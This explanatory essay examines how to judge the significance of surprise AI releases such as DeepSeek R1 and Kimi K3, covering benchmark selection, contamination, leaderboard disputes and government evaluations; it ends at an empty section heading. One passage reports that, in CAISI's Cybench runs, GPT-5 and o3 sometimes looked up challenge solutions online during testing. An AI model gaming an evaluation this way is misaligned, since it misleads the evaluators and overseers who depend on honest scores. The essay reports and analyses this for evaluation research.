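# Why it is hard to judge the significance of a surprise AI success

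## Two surprise releases and the different meanings of "significant"

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its artificial intelligence (AI) model R1 in January 2025, and another Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models came close to the best American ones and surprised most people outside the field, and share prices fell in several countries after each release. They are the clearest recent cases of a recurring problem, in which a developer that few people were watching releases an excellent model and investors, officials and researchers disagree within days about whether anything lasting has changed.

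### Some terms

Both companies make large language models, which are programs that write answers, essays or computer code by taking in text and repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The models handle text in small pieces called tokens, each about four Latin characters or one Chinese character, according to The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI?* (2025). Companies that sell access to a model charge by the million tokens, with separate prices for what the user sends and what the model returns. What a model learns in training is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers, or trillions in the largest models.

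A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. Newspapers usually call such models "open-source". *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) argues that this is inaccurate when the training data stays secret, as DeepSeek's did. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into six small models, which it published. Companies object when rivals distill their models without permission, and on 29 January 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested that DeepSeek might have done this to its models.

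Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. MATH, for example, has 12,500 mathematics problems ranging from high-school to competition level, with 5,000 reserved for testing. The frontier is the set of most capable publicly released models at a given date, and a developer's lag behind it is usually stated in months. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier reached the trailing model's current level. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the trailing developer will need to reach today's frontier.

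Export controls, finally, are the US rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The US government introduced the broad version in October 2022. Because of these rules, a strong Chinese model raises questions about US policy as well as engineering.

### DeepSeek up to 27 January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015. The fund used AI to pick its trades, which takes a lot of computing power. *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek* (Baptista, 2025) traced the hardware through the fund's website and social media posts. High-Flyer began operating a cluster of 1,100 Nvidia A100 chips in 2020 and completed another of about 10,000 a year later for one billion yuan, both before the United States banned exports of the A100 to China. Few people took Liang's plan for the larger cluster seriously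 at the time. A business partner told the Financial Times that Liang first came across as a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who talked about building a 10,000-chip cluster, as repeated in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025).

In 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would pursue artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, and set up DeepSeek to do it. DeepSeek's staff was small. According to Jiang's *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'*, the report on the V3 model credits 150 researchers and engineers and another 31 people who worked on data. Liang had told an interviewer that most of the developers were new graduates or early in their careers. The company's first model, released in January 2024, made little impression on the market, but its V2 model, released that May, started a price war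 among Chinese AI providers, according to *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI* (Liu, Qu and Jia, 2025).

So specialists had reason to know the name and to expect R1. In September 2024 OpenAI had introduced o1, the first prominent "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Well before R1 came out, DeepSeek put a free preview called R1-lite online and said it would release the full model openly. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article on the preview, reported that R1-lite matched o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks.

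The public sequence then ran as follows.

- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek released V3, a conventional language model without special reasoning training, and reported a final training run of under six million dollars. Specialists admired it, but attention had already moved to reasoning models.
- 10 January 2025: DeepSeek's free chatbot app, which ran on V3, appeared, by the reckoning in Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Another tracking firm starts its count on 15 January.
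- 20 January: DeepSeek (2025) released R1 with its weights, under a licence that allows commercial use, and claimed "performance on par with OpenAI-o1".
- 27 January: The app passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US store. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17% that day. President Trump called DeepSeek's arrival a "wake-up call" for American companies, as DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) recorded.

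The market shock came a week after the release. The model did not change in that week, but many more people tried it or read about it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study from Italy's central bank, attributes the delay to the time it took for adoption figures and outside analyses to circulate. This fits the download data cited in Semafor's *DeepSeek AI underscores consumers' willingness to embrace Chinese tech* (2025), which put almost 70% of the app's first two million downloads in the last three days of the count. According to *DeepSeek*, an article on the University of Technology Sydney's website, most people in China had not heard of the company before the weekend preceding the shock.

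Moonshot AI published a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on 20 January, the same day as R1. Moonshot reported that it scored 77.5% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition exam that developers often use as a benchmark, where R1 scored 79.8%. R1 became famous, while Moonshot lost ground over the following months.

### Moonshot AI up to July 2026

Moonshot had been the better known of the two companies in China. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded it in Beijing in 2023 with fellow graduates of Tsinghua University. Its chatbot, Kimi, came out that October and stood out for the length of text it could handle, which was 200,000 Chinese characters at first and two million by early 2024. Moonshot raised more than $1.3 billion in 2024 and claimed 36 million monthly users that November, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado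 Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026).

DeepSeek's success undid much of this. The Mainstream (2025) reported that by June 2025 Kimi had dropped from third to seventh place among Chinese AI apps by monthly users. Investors began asking about the quality of the models instead of user growth. Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned its K1 model and put its resources into a successor, K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. It also copied DeepSeek by publishing the model's weights, and Moonshot's engineers told The Wire China that K2 relied heavily on DeepSeek's model. Later versions won users among programmers in Silicon Valley. In March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged that one of its coding assistants ran on Kimi K2.5.

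By the summer of 2026, Moonshot was no longer obscure to people who built software with AI. The surprise was how close K3 came to the frontier.

- 16 July 2026: Moonshot released K3 on its own services and promised the weights by 27 July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. In blind comparisons on the testing site Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) appeared the same day.
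- 17 July: Chip shares, already falling that week, fell further, and the shares of the rival Chinese developer Z.ai lost almost 30%. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, had the comparison in print that afternoon.

Moonshot AI was more modest about K3 than most of its admirers were, and its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), placed the model's overall performance behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios added that K3 had been available for only hours and that outsiders could not yet inspect it or run it themselves. The weights became public on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The first verdicts on K3 came ten days before then, whereas anyone with the hardware could have examined R1 for a week before the markets moved.

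### Five questions in one

Early coverage of both releases tended to run several claims together. Within a few sentences, Bloomberg's *China's DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) went from the app's download rank to America's lead in AI, then to the model's quality, its reported cost and the price of Asian technology shares. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) fitted the American lead, the limits of chip controls and the wisdom of American AI spending into one sentence. Each of these may be a fair thing to report. They are still answers to different questions, and a model can be significant in one respect and ordinary in another. At least five questions hide in "is this significant?":

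1. How capable is the model now?
2. Has the pace of progress changed?
3. Has AI become cheaper to make or to run?
4. Who gains or loses commercially?
5. Has a national lead changed?

R1 shows how far apart the answers can be.

R1 did very well on capability. DeepSeek claimed that it matched o1 on mathematics, code and reasoning, and early users broadly agreed that on many tasks it was well ahead of every model except o1 and OpenAI's newer o3. The Second Thoughts blog post *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, which collected their reactions soon after the release, still rated R1 slightly below o1. R1 was weaker at software engineering and follow-up questions, and it could not take in very long documents. The post also suggested that people overrated R1 a little because they liked its style and enjoyed reading its reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

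It was much harder to say whether the pace of progress had changed. The researcher Liu Zhiyuan told Liu and colleagues that Chinese companies had usually trailed OpenAI by about six months, and R1 came roughly four months after o1. That is a difference of two months, based on one pair of releases. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that the change was temporary. Because reasoning training was new and still cheap, he said, several companies could do it well for a short time if they already had a strong base model. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip controls at the time, so this explanation suited him. It was also testable, since it implied that the gap would widen again as the leaders spent more on this kind of training.

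Making a model and running it are separate expenses. For users, the drop in price was large and easy to check. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. The low price did not depend on DeepSeek's generosity, because other companies could host the published weights and charge what their own chips cost them. The cost of making R1 was far less certain. The widely reported figure came from DeepSeek itself and covered only the last training run of V3.

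Investors quickly judged that R1 would hurt chipmakers and sold their shares. But Taboga notes that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Although R1 was a Chinese model, it soon helped some American companies that had no part in developing it, and it hurt a Chinese rival. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was offering R1 to its customers by 29 January, and Amazon's cloud business followed the next day. The Chinese rival was Moonshot, which had a comparable model. MoneyWeek's *Yang Zhilin* quotes the Financial Times calling R1 an "existential test" for the company.

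Judgments of what R1 meant for the national lead contradicted each other. Second Thoughts stated in its subtitle that R1 did not mean "China Has Caught Up". Two months later, Fortune published Gordon (2025), *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead*, about the same model. A national lead depends on things that cannot be learned from one model, such as how many other developers are near the frontier, what the leading companies have built but not released, and how many chips each side can buy. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted in Second Thoughts, thought it safe to assume that almost every major laboratory already had an o1-level model internally. If so, R1 had caught up with the models on sale, but its distance from the best unreleased models was unknown.

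K3 differed from R1, although commentators used the same label for both. Within the week, Liu (2026) asked in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* whether it applied to K3. K3 was at least as near the frontier as R1 had been, but Moonshot did not sell it as a bargain. It charged $15 per million output tokens, against $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Fable 5. K3 also used many tokens per answer and produced them slowly. Taboga considered all three factors and concluded that K3 offered no drop in cost like R1's. An investor who had inferred from R1 in 2025 that a surprise Chinese release means cheaper AI would have misjudged K3 in 2026.

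### The first week and the first year

The answers also depend on when people give them. In the first week, people had DeepSeek's own scores, a few days of informal trials, download rankings and share prices. Much of the rest was guesswork, and the better commentators said so. Second Thoughts could only guess when DeepSeek had started work on R1, and therefore how long the work had taken.

A year later there were records of use, company accounts, successor models and a peer-reviewed account of R1's development, published in September 2025. That evidence is better for judging consequences, but it also reflects everything else that happened in the meantime. Nvidia's growth shows that demand for chips did not collapse after R1, but not what demand would have been without it. Hindsight is also unfair to early judges, because the outcome of a forecast made on 27 January 2025 does not by itself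 show whether the forecast was reasonable. The record therefore has to include what the forecaster could have known.

R1's significance is easier to judge than K3's because R1 came out almost two years ago, while K3 has been out for less than five months as of early December 2026. Within days of K3's release, Anthropic brought out Claude Opus 5, which passed K3 on the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That settles K3's place in the ranking for that month but leaves the other four questions about it open.

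## Benchmark scores from the developer and from independent testers

When Moonshot released K3, the broadest evidence of what it could do was Moonshot's own table of scores. Most releases start this way. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, told the US House science committee that the first American reaction to DeepSeek was based only on DeepSeek's own analysis. A developer's scores can be accurate and still mislead, because the developer chooses the tests, the settings and the models to compare against.

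### K3's launch table

The table compared K3 with five other models across 35 rows. A day later, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 rows, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The news site The Decoder counted about seven first places for K3 and the most for Fable 5. Moonshot AI itself ranked K3 third overall and admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

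All of these counts depend on which tests Moonshot put in the table. Of the 35 rows, 12 were vision tests and 12 were agent tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet. scaling01 pointed out that the table had no tests of long documents, no cybersecurity or other safety-related tests and no serious mathematics. Five tests appeared twice, once with tools and once without, so the 35 rows covered 30 different tests.

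Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, tested K3 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems. K3 solved about 39% of that tier, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. If the benchmark table had included a few mathematics results like these, K3 would have looked much further from the top.

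Counting wins also treats a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a lead of ten points. Six of K3's twelve wins over Fable 5 were by one point or less, and on SpreadsheetBench 2 the score was 34.8 to 34.7. Differences of this size are mostly noise. K3 beat Fable 5 by 0.9 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an uncertainty of about two points for each model's score on that test.

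Scores on coding and agent tests also depend on the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, runs the tools it asks for and keeps a record of its work. Moonshot used three harnesses (its own, Anthropic's and OpenAI's) and took many of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards or the rivals' announcements. This could bias the comparison, but the harness made little difference where Moonshot disclosed a cross-check. On the programming test DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in the one used for the official leaderboard. K3's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on BrowseComp, a web-research test, did depend on a different set-up choice. K3 scored 91.2 with a method that compresses its working notes when they grow long, and 90.4 without it, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

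All of K3's scores came from its "max" effort setting. Developers of reasoning models let users choose an effort level, which affects how many tokens the model uses on a problem. Moonshot compared K3 with rivals at or near their own top settings, which seems fair, but each company decides what "max" means. The table had no column for tokens, time or money, so it gives an idea of K3's best performance but very little idea of what someone on an ordinary budget would get.

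Some of the answers scored as Fable 5's came from the older Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable 5 refused a request under Anthropic's usage policy. K3's largest win over Fable 5 was seven points on SWE Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs. In the model card for the published weights, Moonshot AI disclosed that Fable 5 had hit this fallback on 35% of the tasks and that this may have lowered its score. Paying customers meet the same refusals, so the SWE Marathon result is a fair guide to the product but a poor guide to the underlying model's capability.

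These problems are not limited to Chinese developers. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had altered the benchmark, which Reiter thinks may have been justified, but the change made comparison with other models meaningless. The wording of a prompt can also affect scores. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on mathematics tests with a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower.

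### Leaked questions and saturated tests

A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions. This is called contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, so once a benchmark is public, copies of its questions and answers can end up in the training data by accident. A developer can also train a model on thousands of problems that closely resemble the test. The score then overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar work, even though no test questions leaked.

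Some leaks happen during the test itself. CAISI read transcripts of models attempting Cybench, a public set of 40 security challenges. In some runs the model had looked up the solution online, which the final scores alone would not have revealed. GPT-5 did this three times and OpenAI's o3 once. CAISI found no such cases among the DeepSeek models it checked.

Saturation is a simpler problem. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, the test can no longer separate them, and a weaker model that does the same appears to have caught up. OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard high-school mathematics problems, became saturated in about a year. In a table that CAISI published in December 2025, R1 scored 58.3% and GPT-5 scored 91.9%. By July 2026, all five models in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 scored between 97% and 100%.

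The same report shows that a saturated test can hide a large gap between models. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret, gives a model a working command-line program in one programming language, asks it to rebuild the program in another, and uses hidden test cases to check whether the new version works. On that benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 80.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%.

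### Arena's user votes

Arena avoids leaked answers because it has no answer key. A user types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into chess-style ratings, which account for the strength of each opponent. K3's rating for front-end code, meaning the visible parts of websites, was 1,679, compared with 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 corresponds to users preferring K3 in about 57% of direct comparisons.

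K3 placed lower in Arena's general text ranking. It came ninth, up from 38th for its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* listed the front-end win first in its evidence and reported only one result from the text ranking, that K3 had finished ahead of Opus 4.8. A preference for K3's web pages is weak evidence that China has erased America's lead.

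Arena's ratings had already been in dispute for more than a year. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of its comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Arena let some companies test many unpublished versions of a model and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Every rating depends partly on luck, so a company that publishes the highest of 27 ratings is partly selecting for luck.

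Singh and colleagues also found that some companies got far more data from Arena than others. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received just under 30%. To test how much the data helped, the researchers trained models with different shares of it and evaluated them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought Arena was showing one of them too rarely. They disclosed this in the paper.

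Arena disputed much of the paper, saying that its rules on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. The paper estimated that private testing can add over 100 points, but Arena objected that this came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this bonus shrinks as new votes come in. It had a good point about ArenaHard, which uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so a gain there need not carry over to votes by people. Arena did agree to mark some scores as "provisional" until users had cast 2,000 fresh votes. Willison, a software developer who follows the field closely, thought Arena's first public reply had missed the most interesting point. He argued that companies have a strong incentive to build for the leaderboard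 if they can quietly withdraw their weaker versions, and that the public never sees how those versions did.

A bonus of 11 points would not explain K3's lead of 48, but a bonus of 100 would. The size of K3's bonus, if any, depends on how many versions Moonshot tried on the site beforehand. I would still treat the front-end result as evidence of a narrow skill, because users can judge at a glance whether a web page looks good. Their votes are much less reliable on whether the underlying code is sound.

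### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

Independent testers can avoid several of these problems by choosing the tests themselves, running every model under the same conditions and keeping some questions secret. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce, has done the most such testing of Chinese models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the agency's first large evaluation of DeepSeek's models, came out in September 2025, eight months after R1. It compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software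 engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The individual scores in CAISI's December 2025 table show how much the choice of test matters for R1 in particular. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, R1 scored 87.5% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, R1 scored 16.7% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. GPT-5 was more than six months newer, so the comparison is unfair to R1. But anyone who saw only the MMLU-Pro scores would have concluded that models had barely improved in that time.

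CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). It downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gave every model the same token budget on the agent tests. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were held-out: PortBench and the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Only a few outside parties may have seen the semi-private tasks. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved, except for PortBench, which gives partial credit.

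| Benchmark | Field | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
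| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software | Held-out | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Held-out | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |

On the public mathematics tests, V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 or came within three points of it, but on the two held-out tests it was 33 and 34 points behind. DeepSeek's own report had put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, whereas CAISI estimated from the model's scores that it lagged by about eight months.

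The table is good evidence that V4 Pro was well short of the frontier, but weak evidence about why its public scores looked better. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained on the public tests, and the two software benchmarks seem to support it. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public one and by 34 on the secret one, PortBench. Saturation cannot explain this difference, because GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both, with 81% and 78%. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had almost the same scores as V4 Pro on both, 73% and 41%. PortBench may simply be a harder kind of task, which widens the gap between strong and middling models wherever they come from. V4 Pro was also 39 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, and this further weakens the case that DeepSeek trained on the public tests.

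### Public and private tests across many models

A wider comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, found a similar split. It measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each score threshold, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. Recent open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

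The compilers suspected that open-weight models trail closed ones by more on private benchmarks because their developers either fail to filter benchmark questions out of the training data or tune the models towards the tests. There are other possible reasons, several of which the compilers raised. The private benchmarks covered a different mix of skills, and all three "reasoning" benchmarks were private. To protect secret questions, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and developers of closed models had received some ARC tasks through their servers, so the private gap may look somewhat larger than it is. Even so, public scores alone probably make a new open-weight model look a few months closer to the frontier than it is.

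### Objections to CAISI

Because PortBench's tasks are secret, outsiders cannot check them for faults or for a choice of programs that happens to suit some models. CAISI has explained what sort of task it sets and how it scores the results, and has promised a fuller account. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, counts as private any evaluator that hides some or all of its process, which includes PortBench. Publishing the tasks would let outsiders check them, but would also expose them to the contamination that CAISI built the test to avoid.

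CAISI also works for a government with a stake in the results. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". CAISI was more careful, describing the results as preliminary and its measurements as having "methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, attacked the framing and pointed out that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. The evaluation was also slightly out of date when it was published, because DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp that same week, as Tom's Hardware noted.

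A different objection to the cost comparisons is that the result depends on which American model CAISI picks. In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level on 13 benchmarks. This surprised readers who knew DeepSeek for its low prices, but the claim was only about one well-chosen American model. In 2026 CAISI adopted a rule that excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models had solved, so the result leaves out money spent on failures. It also does not show what a buyer would save by moving from GPT-5.5 to V4 Pro, because the rule excluded that comparison.

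CAISI has addressed some of these concerns. For V4 Pro, it committed to its full suite of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which the model did well. It first reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond to rule out faults in its own set-up. For GLM-5.2, it did the same on two tests and used the prompt that raised Z.ai's mathematics scores. Its findings have also been mixed. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and the cost result for DeepSeek went from unfavourable in 2025 to mostly favourable in 2026.

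These answers are sound but limited. Fixing the suite in advance stops a tester from choosing tests by their results, but the tester still decides which skills to count. CAISI gives cybersecurity the same weight as mathematics, and a hospital or a school might not. Reproducing a score on GPQA Diamond shows that the model was running properly, not that PortBench is a good test. CAISI also drew a chart that set DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside the ones in CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lagged, which makes the contrast sharper than in the full table.

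### K3 in the UK-US cyber assessment

K3's launch table had no cybersecurity row. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had said it would test K3 once the weights were public. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the launch and three days before the weights were released.

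One of the institutes' two tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks that measure how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%, K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. K3 did not reach the most serious level of exploit on any task, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation for K3's uneven results.

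The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best models had done so in six or seven out of ten.

The institutes rightly called the results preliminary. Because of the way K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their usual tests. K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. The simulated network had no active defenders. The American models also ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare maximum ability but does not match what the public can use. None of these limitations comes close to explaining the 44-point gap on ExploitBench. K3 was a clear improvement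 on GLM-5.2, which was only a month older, but it was still far behind the leaders in cybersecurity, which Moonshot's table had left out.

### What a first-week score can establish

High scores are more informative than low ones in the first week. If a model solves hard problems that its developer could not have seen, it has shown an ability that later tests are unlikely to disprove. A low score may only mean that the tester set the model up badly. Moonshot warned that K3's output could become "highly unstable" if a harness failed to pass its earlier reasoning back to it, which is an easy mistake to make with a new model. It was therefore useful for CAISI to reproduce a developer's score before reporting its own.

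Until K3's weights came out, testers had to use hosted services, and sending secret questions to a developer's servers in effect shows them to the developer. R1's testers could avoid this from the first day by running the model themselves.

Benchmark scores can also change within a week of launch. Moonshot's later model card, which took some of its scores from leaderboards as they stood on 23 July, differed from the launch table in several rows. K3's score rose from 73.2 to 76.5 on the agent test Toolathlon and from 37.6 to 41.0 on APEX-Agents. Both changes moved K3 from behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to ahead of them. Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose from 84.6 to 88.0, which cut K3's lead there from 3.7 points to 0.3. Changes of three or four points are larger than many of the margins that people were counting as wins.

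A day after the launch, scaling01 concluded that K3 was comparable to the current American models at coding, but that Moonshot's table could not show that K3 was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's weak results in advanced mathematics and cybersecurity, which arrived the same week, did not contradict the table because it did not cover those skills.

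## Converting scores into a lag in months and testing for a break in trend

K3's standing varied widely from one test to another. To get from mixed results to a lag such as "four months behind", an analyst has to turn many scores into one estimate of ability and then work out when the frontier reached that ability. Different choices in these steps gave lags for K3 from just over one month to six months, and a forecast version gave eleven.

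### From task results to one ability score

A plain average treats a point gained on an easy test like a point gained on a hard one. Item response theory gets round this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. It comes from the study of human exams, and CAISI applies it with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, the probability that model i solves task j is

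σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). A given difference in ability between two models therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

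CAISI restates θ on a scale like that of chess ratings, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260, each with a margin of about 28 points. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. If V4 Pro solves a task 97% of the time, its odds are 32 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 457 to 1, a success rate of 99.8%. The gap in success rate is 43 percentage points on the first task but under three on the second, which is why the two models looked alike on the saturated mathematics contests.

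Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which also narrows the gap between models' scores. Suppose V4 Pro solves half the tasks on a test 97% of the time and the other half 3% of the time. It scores 50% overall, but the formula gives GPT-5.5 only about 65%, because the easy half leaves little room for improvement and the hard half is still too hard. CAISI avoids this problem by fitting its statistical model to individual tasks. Tasks near an AI model's level count for more in the fit, because a task the model solves 97% of the time is only about a ninth as informative about its ability as one it solves half the time.

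The lag still depends on judgment. CAISI weights its five fields equally, so among the nine tests it ran on V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as the three mathematics contests together. V4 Pro was far behind on ARC-AGI-2 and almost level in mathematics, so other weights would have produced a different lag from the same data. The formula also assumes that a model has a single ability across all tests. But the scores on SWE-bench Verified (74% and 81%) correspond to odds of success that differ by a factor of only 1.5, while the odds on the cybersecurity test CTF-Archive-Diamond (32% and 71%) differ by a factor of about five. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can explain part of this, but the American lead probably also varies between fields, and a single number averages over that variation.

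Epoch AI uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works with whole benchmark scores instead of single tasks and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty, δⱼ, is the ability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, αⱼ, is steep when a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the score. The predicted score for a model with ability θᵢ is σ(αⱼ(θᵢ − δⱼ)). The method can compare models that have not all taken the same tests, which helps with a new release. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

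The scores that Epoch AI (2026) published in May give a rough conversion into time. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 158.2, a gain of about one point a month. At that rate, even small revisions matter. Epoch AI revised DeepSeek V3.2's score from 144.6 in an earlier table to 146.5 in the May table, a change equivalent to about two months of progress, although the model had not changed.

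### From an ability score to a date

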